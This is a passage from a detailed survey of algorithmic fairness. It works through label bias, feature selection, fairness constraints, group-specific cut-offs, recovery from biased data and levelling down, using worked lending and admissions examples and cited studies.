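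With fair active learning, the model was more accurate for women than for men when measured against the recorded labels, and the gap narrowed as the algorithm bought more labels. It was less accurate for women when measured against the simulated outcome, and that gap widened. The results were similar for equal opportunity, which compares the share of positive cases the model recognises in each group. This share was at first higher for women according to the recorded labels, but after about 80 purchases the gap had closed and begun to reverse. According to the simulated outcome, the share was lower for women from the start, and the gap grew. Of the five strategies, uncertainty sampling had the smallest accuracy gap when measured against the recorded labels but the largest when measured against the simulated outcome.

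This simulation is better evidence that recorded labels can mislead an audit than that correct labels would solve the problem. The researchers chose which women to relabel without regard to their features, so a woman with almost no chance of a high income had about a 22% chance of a positive outcome. A model trained on the simulated outcomes would still usually predict a negative outcome for her. Much of the true gap is therefore noise that the simulation created.

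The second test used real disagreement between people over 1,471 Twitter posts, each labelled as offensive or not by about ten of 170 crowd workers. Earlier research had found that people were up to twice as likely to label posts in African American English as offensive. For each post, Li and colleagues used the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between dialects. They treated an earlier majority vote by workers told to consider context as the correct answer. The algorithms started with 10 labels and acquired 10 more in each of 60 rounds.

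With uncertainty sampling, accuracy measured against the workers' labels was higher for posts in African American English, and the gap was closing. Accuracy measured against the majority vote was lower for those posts, and the gap was widening. The workers' labels therefore again made uncertainty sampling look like one of the fairest strategies when it may have been the least fair.

These labels were deliberately chosen as a worst case, since a real project would rarely get every label from the most biased worker available. The majority vote may also be biased, so the true gap could be larger. Li and colleagues do not conclude that collecting data is useless. The results are most worrying for adaptive sampling, because an algorithm that misidentifies the worse-off group will spend the budget on the wrong group.

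### Checking a sample of labels

A lender can look for label bias without relabelling everything. Suppose it picks 100 recorded defaults at random from each group and has someone outside the branches check the bank statements. If 4 of the defaults are wrong in group A and 25 in group B, the difference is 21 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. The lender would need only these 200 checks to find a problem that it could not find by adding millions of rows. It should also check some recorded repayments, because mistakes there would favour borrowers.

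In some fields, software may help find suspicious labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* covers models that outline objects in images, such as organs in scans. It estimates how often each recorded label corresponds to each true label, then measures whether the errors for one group lean in a particular direction. The method does not require knowing the form of the label bias in advance. But any method that infers label errors from a model's disagreement with its labels can fail if the model has learned the same errors. For example, if annotators drew every outline too small for one group, the model might also draw them too small.

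Labels can also be corrected by formula, but according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, existing methods rely on simplifying assumptions about how the errors arise. Checking a sample of the labels can show whether such an assumption is reasonable.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

New features reduce noise when the label records the true outcome, but they can worsen predictions of that outcome when the label is a flawed proxy for it. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) illustrates this with models that predict arrests, although courts want to know about crimes.

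Suppose people in two areas commit two offences a year on average, but police make an arrest for 80% of offences in one area and 40% in the other. One person from each area had two arrests last year. Under a common statistical model of how offending varies between people, we would expect:

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Offences next year | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Arrests next year | 1.8 | 1.1 |

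The person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same record there. A model that predicts arrests and uses the area as an input will still give that person the higher risk score. Without the area, it would give both people the same score, which is closer to the truth.

The general rule follows from a short calculation. Let e be the amount by which a new feature changes someone's prediction. Among people who are otherwise alike, e averages zero, and adding the feature changes the squared error by

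Var(e) − 2Cov(e, Y*).

When the label is the true outcome, the covariance equals Var(e) for an ideal model, so the error falls or stays the same. When the label is a proxy, the feature helps only if the covariance is more than half of Var(e). If a feature is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the true outcome among otherwise similar people, the covariance is negative and the error must rise. A feature with a weak relation in the right direction can also raise the error. However, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra features help or do no harm when the errors in the label are independent of all the features.

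They tested this on a synthetic version of the care-management data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. Two models predicted future costs. One used 150 features, including demographic data and past costs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. However many places the programme had, the smaller model identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and selected more Black patients. A hospital that can't change the label may therefore still benefit from removing past costs from the model's inputs.

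The criminal justice case is less clear. The researchers had 25,918 real felony arrests but had to simulate who would offend again. Leaving out the area improved predictions if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and arrest record. Including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. Nobody can tell from the arrest data alone which is true.

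### Features that experts define

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested whether a careful choice of features can keep prejudice in the labels out of a model. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as correct. They then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points, with some random variation.

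One model used text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document's content. The researchers did not give it the applicants' gender, but another model could predict gender from the embeddings almost perfectly. To see how much the predictions depended on gender, the researchers changed names, pronouns and similar clues in each application and compared the male and female versions. When the labels favoured men by 2 points, the predicted difference between the two versions grew by about 1.8 points. When the labels favoured men most, almost no women remained among the top 20% of applicants.

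Even with names, pronouns and similar clues removed, a model given the applications of a random man and a random woman could still correctly identify which was the man's 81% of the time.

The researchers then replaced the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant: 335 for academic records, 39 for recommendation letters, 14 for essays and 8 for work history. A language model scored each application on all of them. Changing the gender clues barely changed the predictions of the model using these measures. At every level of label bias, this model selected the best-qualified and most gender-balanced group of all the methods tested. A model with both the embeddings and the measures predicted the biased labels better but the original scores worse, as the calculation above would suggest.

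The test favoured the method in two ways. The same programme's staff helped design the measures and produced the scores that counted as correct. The artificial prejudice also applied equally to all women, whereas real prejudice might mean undervaluing experience that women are more likely to have, such as public service. A model could learn this prejudice from the labels even through a relevant measure. Islev and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that a good rubric takes a lot of time and expertise to build.

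### Finding what is missing

When the labels are sound and noise causes the gap, a lender needs to know which new feature to buy. Chen and colleagues look for clusters of similar people in which the gap between groups is unusually large. A new feature might explain why outcomes vary within such a cluster if the existing features do not.

For the Adult census data, they formed clusters by splitting people at the average value of one feature at a time. The largest contrast they describe is between managers or executives (12% of the sample) and everyone else. The table gives the share of high earners the model missed.

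| Occupation | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and executives | 41.2% | 15.7% | 25.5 points |
| All others | 54.3% | 46.1% | 8.2 points |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the available features explain managers' pay better for men than for women. "Manager" could mean someone who runs a shop or someone who runs a large company, so splitting the category might help the model identify more high-earning women.

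The table does not prove that a feature is missing. If high pay is much more common among male managers, a model will identify a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, even when the features are equally informative about both sexes. The model also misses more high-earning women in other occupations than in the cluster with the largest gap, so a developer who wants to reduce women's errors might start with those occupations. With 105 columns to choose from, some splits will show large gaps by chance, so the developer should check the result on new data.

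Chen and colleagues also grouped intensive care patients by the topics in their clinical notes. Error rates for different ethnic groups ranged from 12% to 30% among cancer patients and from 5% to 20% among heart patients. They say a hospital could respond by collecting more features for these patients or data on more patients like them. Grouping patients this way can identify where error rates differ, but not which kind of data would reduce the differences.

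A small pilot can help decide. In the first section's example, rent records split group B's 60 low scorers into two halves with repayment rates of 70% and 10%. The difference of 60 percentage points has a standard error of about 10, so 60 records would be enough to detect it. But the lender would have to approve all 60 applicants to see the outcomes. If it gained $500 on each repaid loan and lost $500 on each default, the 24 repayments and 36 defaults would cost it $6,000.

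### Measuring only the people who need it

Once the lender knows that rent records are useful, it can buy them for only some applicants. In active feature collection, a model first scores people on the features it already has, and the institution pays for more information only where that could change the decision. The lender could immediately approve applicants who score 0.9 and request rent records only for those who score 0.4.

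In the example, this means buying 80 records instead of 200. Either way, the share of group B's creditworthy applicants who get a loan rises from 60% to 95%. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (Cooper, 2020) describes a growing field called "active fairness", which aims to collect better features so that a model can be as accurate as possible while meeting a chosen fairness measure.

The admissions experiment measured how extra features affect a gap, although it added them for every applicant. When Islev and colleagues trained the text-embedding model on the original scores, without added prejudice, it still rated male versions of applications 0.67 points lower than female versions. They suggest that the embeddings missed relevant information about academic performance and that the model used gender as a substitute. The difference almost disappeared when they added the 396 measures. This is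 consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument that better measurement can narrow a gap without a constraint. But the new measures came from documents the applicants had already submitted, so the experiment provides little evidence about the cost of obtaining new information.

### The burden of extra measurement

Extra measurement often falls most heavily on the group that institutions already watch most closely. Of the 80 people whose rent history the lender would examine, 60 are in group B, even though its rule never mentions group membership. Cooper objects more strongly to a proposal by Dutta and colleagues to collect extra features only for the disadvantaged group. They show that this can make the group's outcomes easier to predict without changing results for anyone else. Cooper replies that collecting data is often a form of surveillance, and that exempting the advantaged group gives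 it a further privilege.

Cooper points to the long history of surveillance of minorities in the United States, including Black activists, Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and Muslims since 2001. Cooper thinks collecting extra data on such groups to decide who gets a mortgage would almost certainly be unfair, but that it might be more acceptable in health care.

Cooper also considers one reply, which is to limit surveillance explicitly and look for a few highly informative features instead of collecting everything available. The lender could also request rent records from everyone, but it would then examine 120 more people whose decisions would not change. Or it could let refused applicants choose whether to provide the records. That gives people more control, though a lender might start to treat not sharing as a bad sign.

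Not using the rent records also has a downside, because the lender then refuses 21 more people in group B who would repay. They might well accept a check of their rent payments in return for a loan. But the other 39 low scorers would also give up some privacy, and 9 of them would get loans and later default.

Several of the improvements described above did not require collecting more data about people. The care-management researchers changed the label using records the hospital already had, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues got better results by removing features. An institution should try both before asking people for more information.

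Closer monitoring can also create label bias. If the lender reviews group B's accounts every week and group A's every month, it will probably record more late payments in group B even if both groups pay late equally often. A model trained on those records would rate group B as riskier, which could seem to justify monitoring group B even more closely.

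## Group membership and fairness constraints

A lender that can't get better labels or new measurements can still apply a fairness constraint using the data it has. The constraint adds information about who belongs to which group and what relation should hold between the groups, such as equal approval rates among people who would repay. That relation may only express what the lender wants, or it may rest on a claim about the world, for example that both groups are equally likely to repay, regardless of the records. The constraint can make the model more accurate if the claim is true and the records are wrong, but it usually makes the model less accurate if the claim is false.

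### Before, during and after training

In general form, the lender looks for the classifier h that minimises

error(h), subject to gap(h) ≤ ε,

where gap(h) is the chosen group gap and ε is the largest gap the lender will accept. For equalized odds, which compares two rates, the gap is the larger of the two differences between groups. Setting ε to 0 demands exact equality, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint.

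Developers can pursue this goal at three stages. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested methods of each kind:

- Before training, the developer changes the data. The method LTDD uses linear regression to find the parts of other features that go with group membership, and removes them.
- During training, the developer changes what the model learns to do. In adversarial debiasing, a second model tries to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, and training penalises the first model when the guesses succeed.
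- After training, the developer leaves the model alone and changes the decisions, often by giving each group its own cut-off.

The stage at which a fairness constraint is applied affects how much group data the developer needs. In *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a scale from having no group data, to having it for a validation sample or the training set, to having it for every new applicant. Group-specific cut-offs require each new applicant's group. Methods that act during training often need group data only until training ends, but they take more engineering work because a technique that suits one type of model may not suit another.

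### Group-specific cut-offs

In the table from the first section, the lender approves 90% of the people in group A who would repay and 60% of those in group B. Suppose the lender wants equal opportunity and will accept λ extra errors to close a gap of 100 percentage points.

Approving someone in group B with a score of p adds an error if the person defaults and avoids one if the person repays, so it adds 1 − 2p errors on average. It also narrows the gap by p/60 on average, because 60 people in the group would repay. The approval is worthwhile if λp/60 is at least 1 − 2p, which means

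p ≥ 1/(2 + λ/60).

Approvals in group A widen the gap, so the cut-off there is higher:

p ≥ 1/(2 − λ/80).

Raising λ from 0 to 30 moves the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 in group B and from 0.5 to 0.62 in group A. Nobody in group A scores between 0.5 and 0.62, so decisions for that group stay the same. The 60 low scorers in group B are now exactly at their cut-off, so the lender can approve as many of them as it needs by lottery.

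| Permitted gap in equal opportunity | Low scorers approved in group B | Repayers approved in group B | Errors in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 0 | 60% | 44 |
| 10 points | 30 | 80% | 50 |
| 0 points | 45 | 90% | 53 |

Of the 45 extra borrowers, 18 repay and 27 default. Closing the gap this way adds 0.3 errors per percentage point, while refusing high scorers in group A would add about 0.7. Using the rent records from the first section worked better than either because it narrowed the gap and also cut total errors to 32.

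According to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), for many common fairness measures, the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint is the most accurate unconstrained classifier with adjusted cut-offs. If the developer may not use group membership when making decisions, the adjustment depends on the probability that a person belongs to each group, given their other features. For example, if group B needs a lower cut-off to meet the constraint, an applicant from a neighbourhood where most people belong to group B would get a lower cut-off, whichever group the applicant belongs to.

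### How the methods compare

If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, more elaborate methods can do little better than group-specific cut-offs. Cruz and Hardt tested this in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) with 11,000 models, most trained on the census data that Ding and colleagues assembled. They compared four ordinary types of model with five methods that impose fairness before or during training.

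Earlier comparisons had often put cut-offs at a disadvantage. Some gave the competing method a better underlying model, and others required exact equality between groups from cut-offs but not from the competing method. Cruz and Hardt corrected both problems. They first removed the fairness constraint from every model by choosing the cut-offs that made it most accurate, a step they call unprocessing. They then took the most accurate model and set group-specific cut-offs for each permitted gap between groups. The result matched or beat all the other models at every permitted gap. One popular method that acts during training also took about ten times as long to run as ordinary training.

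These experiments used only tabular data and assumed that the developer knows everyone's group. Hsu and colleagues varied how much the developer knew about group membership in a benchmark of nearly 400 combinations on ten datasets. They wanted scores to mean the same thing in every group, and measured this by the calibration error of the worst group. This was hard without any group data, but methods that used group data only during training helped substantially. An ordinary ensemble of decision trees often did better on both fairness and performance than neural networks with fairness methods added, so changing the type of model may help a developer more than adding a fairness method.

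Some researchers have instead given the task to large language models, using prompts that describe each person in words and include a few labelled examples chosen to balance groups and outcomes. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such methods with eight conventional ones on data about income, reoffending and credit. The conventional methods scored 48% to 60% better on the fairness measures and were 11% more accurate.

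Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, mostly because they used test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome. Switching to these balanced test sets improved the language models' fairness scores by 36% to 138%. The main model in the comparison was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the size of the difference may be out of date, although stronger models showed the same pattern. A prompt also holds only a small part of the training data. A language model trained on all of the data gave competitive results, but its fairness scores were not significantly better than those of conventional methods.

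The choice of datasets weakens many of these comparisons. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting fairness methods, cites research showing that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are not suitable for benchmarking such methods. The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks both rely on at least two of the three.

### Recovering from mislabelled data

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that an equal opportunity constraint can increase accuracy when the labels are wrong in a particular way.

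Suppose an employer has records of 200 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, 100 people have strong applications, of whom 80 are qualified, and 100 have weak ones, of whom 20 are qualified. The best classifier accepts everyone with a strong application, including 80 of the 100 qualified people in each group. Now suppose reviewers recorded a random half of group B's qualified people as unqualified.

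| Group B | Strong application | Weak application |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 80 | 20 |
| Qualified according to the records | 40 | 10 |

Only 40% of group B's strong applicants now appear to be qualified, so a model trained without a constraint rejects the whole group. But the best classifier accepts 40 of the 50 people still recorded as qualified, which is again 80%. Random mistakes remove the same proportion of qualified people from both columns, so they don't change this rate, which is the only one an equal opportunity constraint uses.

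| Rule | Equal opportunity | Errors by the records | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants in A, nobody in B | no | 90 | 140 |
| Accept strong applicants in both groups | yes | 110 | 80 |
| Accept nobody | yes | 150 | 200 |
| Accept everybody | yes | 250 | 200 |

Training picks the first rule if there is no constraint. Under the constraint, the employer can't reject everyone in group B without also rejecting everyone in group A, where the labels are correct and would reveal the errors. Training therefore picks the second rule, which looks worse in the records but is actually the best.

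The theorem also covers people who are missing from the data. Let r be group B's share of the population, η the error rate of the best classifier, and ν the share of group B's positives that someone mislabels. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of group B's true positives and true negatives that remain in the data. With unlimited data, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

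and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

If the first condition fails, the constrained model rejects everybody, and if the second fails, it accepts everybody. In the example, r is 0.5, η is 0.2, ν is 0.5 and nobody is missing, so the left-hand sides are 0.2 and 0.7. If group B is at most a third of the population and η is below 25%, both conditions hold however many of group B's positives are missing or mislabelled, as long as a few correctly labelled ones remain.

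Other constraints are less reliable here. In the example, the best classifier accepts 20 of the 100 people recorded as unqualified in group A, but 60 of the 150 in group B. It therefore appears to violate equalized odds, so training under that constraint rules it out. Requiring equal acceptance rates would work in this example, but it can fail when qualified people are missing from the data, because the best classifier then accepts a smaller share of the remaining rows.

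In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) show that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They extend the theorem to populations where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', up to a limit. They also find conditions under which equal acceptance rates work, and prove a version of the theorem for any population and type of model, provided that the best classifier of that type is already fair and the bias doesn't change the data too much.

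### When the mistakes follow a pattern

The theorem applies only if every qualified person in group B has the same chance of a wrong label. Suppose reviewers instead overlook only the 20 qualified people in group B with weak applications, perhaps because these applicants have unconventional experience. The records then show 80 qualified people, all with strong applications. An unconstrained model would still choose the best rule.

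According to the records, though, that rule accepts 100% of qualified people in group B and 80% in group A. The smallest change that equalises these rates is to reject a fifth of group B's strong applicants at random. This raises true errors in group B from 40 to 52, so the constraint harms the group that the reviewers had already treated unfairly.

If the reviewers had mislabelled 50 qualified people with strong applications and none with weak ones, the best rule would appear to accept only 60% of qualified people in group B. The constrained model would then reject a quarter of group A's strong applicants. It would still make fewer true errors than an unconstrained model that rejected all of group B, but it would no longer be the best classifier.

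The theorem also assumes that the groups have equal base rates, which the employer can't verify from its records. The records would look the same whether half of group B's labels were missing, as in the first example, or the group really had 40 qualified people with strong applications and 10 with weak ones. In the second case, the table's counts of 90 and 110 errors would be correct, and the constraint would add 20 errors instead of removing 60. The employer could find out which case applies by checking a sample of labels, as in the previous section. Blum and Stangl suggest that equal base rates may be a reasonable assumption for some offences, where arrest rates differ widely between groups but offending rates seem similar.

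### The limit set by the data

When the labels are right, the features limit what any fairness constraint can achieve. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines this limit as the highest accuracy any classifier could reach with unlimited data and computing power while keeping the gap between groups within ε. The paper uses the limit to measure aleatoric discrimination, which comes from the population and the features. Epistemic discrimination is how far a real classifier's accuracy falls below the limit.

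With the lender's two scores, the best possible accuracy is 78% without a constraint and 73.5% with exact equal opportunity. If the lender's model met the constraint with an accuracy of 70%, the 3.5-point gap would be epistemic, meaning that a better model or method could close it. Exceeding 73.5% under the constraint would require new features.

To estimate the limit, Wang and colleagues describe a classifier by the share of people with each combination of group and outcome who get each prediction. With two groups and two outcomes, this takes only eight numbers. They look for the numbers that give the highest accuracy under the constraint. They use a 1950s theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to exclude combinations that no classifier could produce from the features. Without this step, the estimated limit was close to perfect accuracy at every permitted gap.

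On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, two existing methods came very close to the estimated limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that developing more methods for such datasets brings diminishing returns. A survey they cite had already counted nearly 400 methods. But they trained and tested on the same rows to remove sampling error, so the result applies when data is plentiful. A lender with few records could fall well short of the limit.

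They then deleted each feature value in Adult with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for women and 10% for men, and replaced each missing value with the feature's most common value. They did the same for Black and white defendants in COMPAS. As more of one group's data went missing, both the limit and the results of the existing method fell substantially. The constraint could still narrow the gap, but only with a large loss of accuracy. An institution in this position should try to recover the missing information before it looks for a better fairness method. Even a better way of filling in the missing values might help, since inserting the most common value also hides which ones were missing.

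A lender would need to estimate its own limit to know which situation it is in. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) proposes estimating this limit from soft labels, which give a probability for each case instead of a yes or no. The method extends Ushio and colleagues' approach to estimating noise and would be just as hard to apply to loans.

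### When a constraint harms every group

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue that common fairness constraints can make all groups worse off. Using data on 18,000 American adults, they trained models to estimate diabetes risk from age and body mass index, with race or ethnicity added in one version. Earlier research suggested that the benefit of screening outweighs its cost and inconvenience, on average, for patients whose risk is above 1.5%.

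A model that ignores race underestimates risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for white patients. For example, it estimates a risk of 1.15% for a slim 30-year-old Asian patient and recommends no screening, although the true risk for such patients is close to 2%. It would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients who should expect to benefit, and would screen about 9% of white patients who should not expect to benefit.

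If the model uses race and applies the 1.5% cut-off to everyone, it recommends screening for 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. The share of people with diabetes whom it misses is below 0.1% for Asian patients and 1.7% for white patients. Equalising either measure requires different cut-offs:

| Rule | Cut-off for white patients | Cut-off for Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk for everyone | 1.5% | 1.5% |
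| Equal screening rates | about 1% | about 2.5% |
| Equal shares of diabetes cases missed | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Under either constraint, white patients with a 1.2% risk would get screening that on average does them more harm than good, and Asian patients with a 2% risk would miss screening they need. The gaps arise because more Asian patients have a risk well above the cut-off, so closing the gaps means treating people with the same risk differently.

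The argument is convincing here because conditions are close to ideal. The survey included laboratory tests, so its labels depend less on who gets to see a doctor, and the number of screening places is not fixed. When labels are biased, a single cut-off can itself be unfair, as it was in the care-management algorithm from the previous section.

A limited budget can also force a choice between helping the most people and dividing help evenly between groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulate a city with $10,000 for rides to court, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse and their rides cost more. Spending the money to maximise attendance gets 730 more people to court, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half of the rides lowers that increase to 710. The researchers say that neither choice is simply correct, and some policymakers might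 well accept 20 fewer appearances for a more even split.

### Equality by lowering performance

A constraint can also close a gap by making results worse for the better-off group without helping anyone else, as when the lender in the first section refused ten of group A's high scorers at random. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects that levelling down denies people something valuable and gives nothing directly to the disadvantaged group. The paper argues that only someone who values equality above everything else, or expects indirect benefits later, could justify it.

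The evidence on how often this happens differs by type of data. In computer vision, Zietlow and colleagues found that fairness methods tended to make results worse for every group, and most of all for the group with the best results. *Software Fairness Dilemma* looked for the same effect in tabular data and found a different pattern. It tested eight methods on 32 tasks with a single group attribute, for a total of 256 comparisons. The table shows the share of these with a statistically significant change.

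| | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, disadvantaged group | 64% | 3% |
| Approval rate, advantaged group | 7% | 52% |
| Approval rate among the qualified, disadvantaged group | 55% | 4% |
| Approval rate among the qualified, advantaged group | 7% | 51% |

The methods mostly moved approvals from one group to the other. The paper calls this a zero-sum trade-off, although the gains and losses did not have to be equal. False approvals also became more common in the disadvantaged group in 61% of comparisons. These can help or harm people depending on the decision. An unqualified person may be glad of a job offer but can be worse off with a loan they cannot repay.

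The researchers then applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains, the advantaged group's results did not change, and overall accuracy changed little, but the total approval rate rose by about 1 percentage point. This approach therefore would not work for an institution with a fixed number of places, only for one with room for a few more approvals.

A rule can also prevent levelling down by limiting the harm in each group instead of the difference between groups. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) describes one that caps the rate of a chosen harm at the same level in every group. Suppose the lender may refuse no more than 15% of creditworthy applicants in any group. It already refuses only 10% in group A, so refusing more applicants there at random would not help it comply. In group B, it has to approve about 38 of the 60 low scorers to bring the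 rate down to 15%, which leaves a gap of 5 percentage points between the groups.

### The cost in four public programmes

Field evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy is often small when an institution can help only a limited number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Machine learning for public policy*, examined four problems, three of them from their own projects with government agencies:

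| Problem | Who or what gets help | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to prevent jail bookings, Kansas | 500 people | race and ethnicity |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | the riskiest of 4,500 properties | neighbourhood income |
| School dropout, El Salvador | 10,000 students | students older than their classmates, others |
| Crowdfunding for US classrooms | 1,000 projects | school poverty |

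In each case, a model ranks people or properties by risk, and the programme helps those ranked highest. The researchers measured recall, the share of those with a real need that the list included, which is the measure used to compare groups under equal opportunity. Before any adjustment, recall was about 50% higher for white people in the jail project, and the gap was far larger in El Salvador. The researchers then set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise recall without changing the length of the list.

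In the jail project, the adjustment lowered precision, the share of the list with a real need, by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the models tested. For individual models, precision typically rose or fell by about 0.9 points. It also hardly changed in the other three settings. The researchers chose the cut-offs on earlier data and tested them on later outcomes, as an agency would have to.

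Adjusting the list for fairness only slightly reduces the number of people in need who are selected, because there are many more people in need than places. Suppose a programme with 500 places moves 50 of them from people with a 50% risk to people in another group with a 48% risk. The expected number of people on the list with a real need falls by one. Rodolfa and colleagues warn that larger adjustments may be necessary when a programme serves most of the population, as diabetes screening does.

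Their result therefore doesn't contradict Chohlas-Wood and colleagues. Precision is an average, so it can stay the same even when some people lose a place to others with slightly lower risk. The study also used past data rather than a live trial and treated the recorded outcomes as correct. If police are more likely to book Black people for the same behaviour, equal recall among people who were booked does not mean equal recall among people who needed mental health care.

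The adjustment was less reliable for small groups. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the population in the jail project, and recall for them after adjustment varied much more from one period to the next. Choosing a separate best model for each group made this worse, apparently because a model that looked best on so few people often did so by chance.

### Group membership as an input

A model can also use group membership to predict outcomes, as the diabetes model did, with or without a fairness constraint. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, study when a policymaker should allow this. They consider every policymaker who prefers an outcome with lower error in both groups and a smaller gap between the groups' errors, however they weigh accuracy against fairness. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of outcomes that no available algorithm can improve on in all three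 respects.

The trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced, meaning that each group has a lower error rate than the other under the rule that is most accurate for it. Suppose the most accurate rule for group A has error rates of 10% in A and 20% in B, and the most accurate rule for group B has error rates of 18% in A and 12% in B. A lender that used the second rule for a random 62.5% of applicants and the first rule for the rest would have an error rate of 15% in both groups. With group-balanced inputs, fairness requires a trade-off between the groups, but never a rule that is worse for both than another available rule.

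The inputs are group-skewed if one group has more errors even under its own best rule. The lender's original features are group-skewed because the same rule is best for both groups but makes more errors in group B. A policymaker who cares enough about equality might still want to close the gap by adding errors, so Liang and colleagues include such outcomes in the frontier. They examined two healthcare datasets and found that one was group-skewed and the other was borderline.

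They prove that when the other inputs are group-balanced, excluding group membership makes every such policymaker worse off. Once group membership is available, excluding any other input that could affect decisions also makes them all worse off. If the law bans group membership as an input, as in American university admissions, some policymakers may do better by excluding test scores too. These results assume that the policymaker can blur the inputs in any way, for example by adding noise, before someone else chooses the most accurate algorithm. A regulator who can only permit or ban an input has fewer options, so a ban might be the best one.

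### Predictions that people use as advice

In many institutions, a person makes the decision after seeing a model's prediction. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that in such cases, hiding group membership from the model can leave the person's prejudice uncorrected. Suppose a reviewer believes that men score 10 points higher than women on a test. If the model gives only the overall average of 60%, the reviewer can conclude that men average 65% and women 55%. Separate averages of 58% for men and 62% for women would contradict that belief.

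In one experiment, participants estimated how well others had done on a maths test. They saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, together with the average score of similar people. For some participants, this average combined men and women, and for others it covered only the test-taker's own gender. Women had done better on the test, but participants who saw combined averages rated men higher overall. Among those who saw separate averages, the difference between ratings of men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

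Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary. They also found that participants rated men and women of the same age and education about equally when given combined averages, but rated women higher when given separate averages, which was closer to the truth. The participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to maths scores among women, rather than marking women down for being women. The ratings also had no consequences for the people being rated, so loan officers or judges might respond differently.

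### Obtaining group data

All of this, except for methods that use no group data, requires an institution to know who belongs to which group. A white paper by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and campaigners, describes the obstacles. Privacy law restricts the collection of data on race, religion and sexuality. When companies ask people directly, many give incomplete or inaccurate answers, and guessing their group from other information is largely inaccurate. Categories also change over time and differ between places. A company that collects the data may face lawsuits if it finds discrimination and has no plan to correct it.

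The white paper also argues that collecting this data can harm marginalised people and draw attention away from whether an institution should use the system at all. Its example is software that helps courts decide whom to hold before trial. Equal error rates between groups would not answer the objection to detaining people because of statistical correlations.

Legal risk may also keep a lender from using group data it has, as in the Upstart case. The EU's new exception for sensitive data doesn't settle whether a lender may apply different cut-offs to different groups.

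Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring how much fairness improves at each level of access before asking for more. A lender could start with a small validation sample of volunteers and use it to choose between models, without recording anyone else's group. The sample would need enough people from each group who would repay. With 60 such people from group B, an approval rate of 60% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the volunteers differ from other applicants, for example because people with poor credit are reluctant to take part, a model that treats the volunteers equally may still treat the rest of their group unfairly.

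## Selecting web data for large pretrained models

An institution that starts from a large pretrained model relies on someone else's choices about data. The model has already learned from billions of web pages or captioned images, and the institution adapts it with far fewer records of its own. For example, Islev and colleagues trained an admissions model on text embeddings.

### From a web crawl to a loan decision

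Suppose a lender wants a language model to read applicants' explanations of missed payments. The model reaches the lender in stages:

1. A program copies pages from the web. Many developers use Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's public collection of such copies.
2. Filters remove pages that seem to be toxic, badly written or in the wrong language.
3. The developer decides what share of the text comes from each source and trains a model to predict it, piece by piece.
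4. The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on selected examples. This often involves a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. The lender may fine-tune it again on its own records.
5. The model reads a new application and gives it a score.

Suppose the filters remove most pages in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. The model is then trained on few sentences like "He be driving", which describes a habit. It may misread applicants who write this way, and the lender may have too few records to correct the problem, even if it balances those records by group as in Alloula and colleagues' experiments. Each step is plausible, but researchers have mostly studied the steps separately.

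### How a filter changes a group's share

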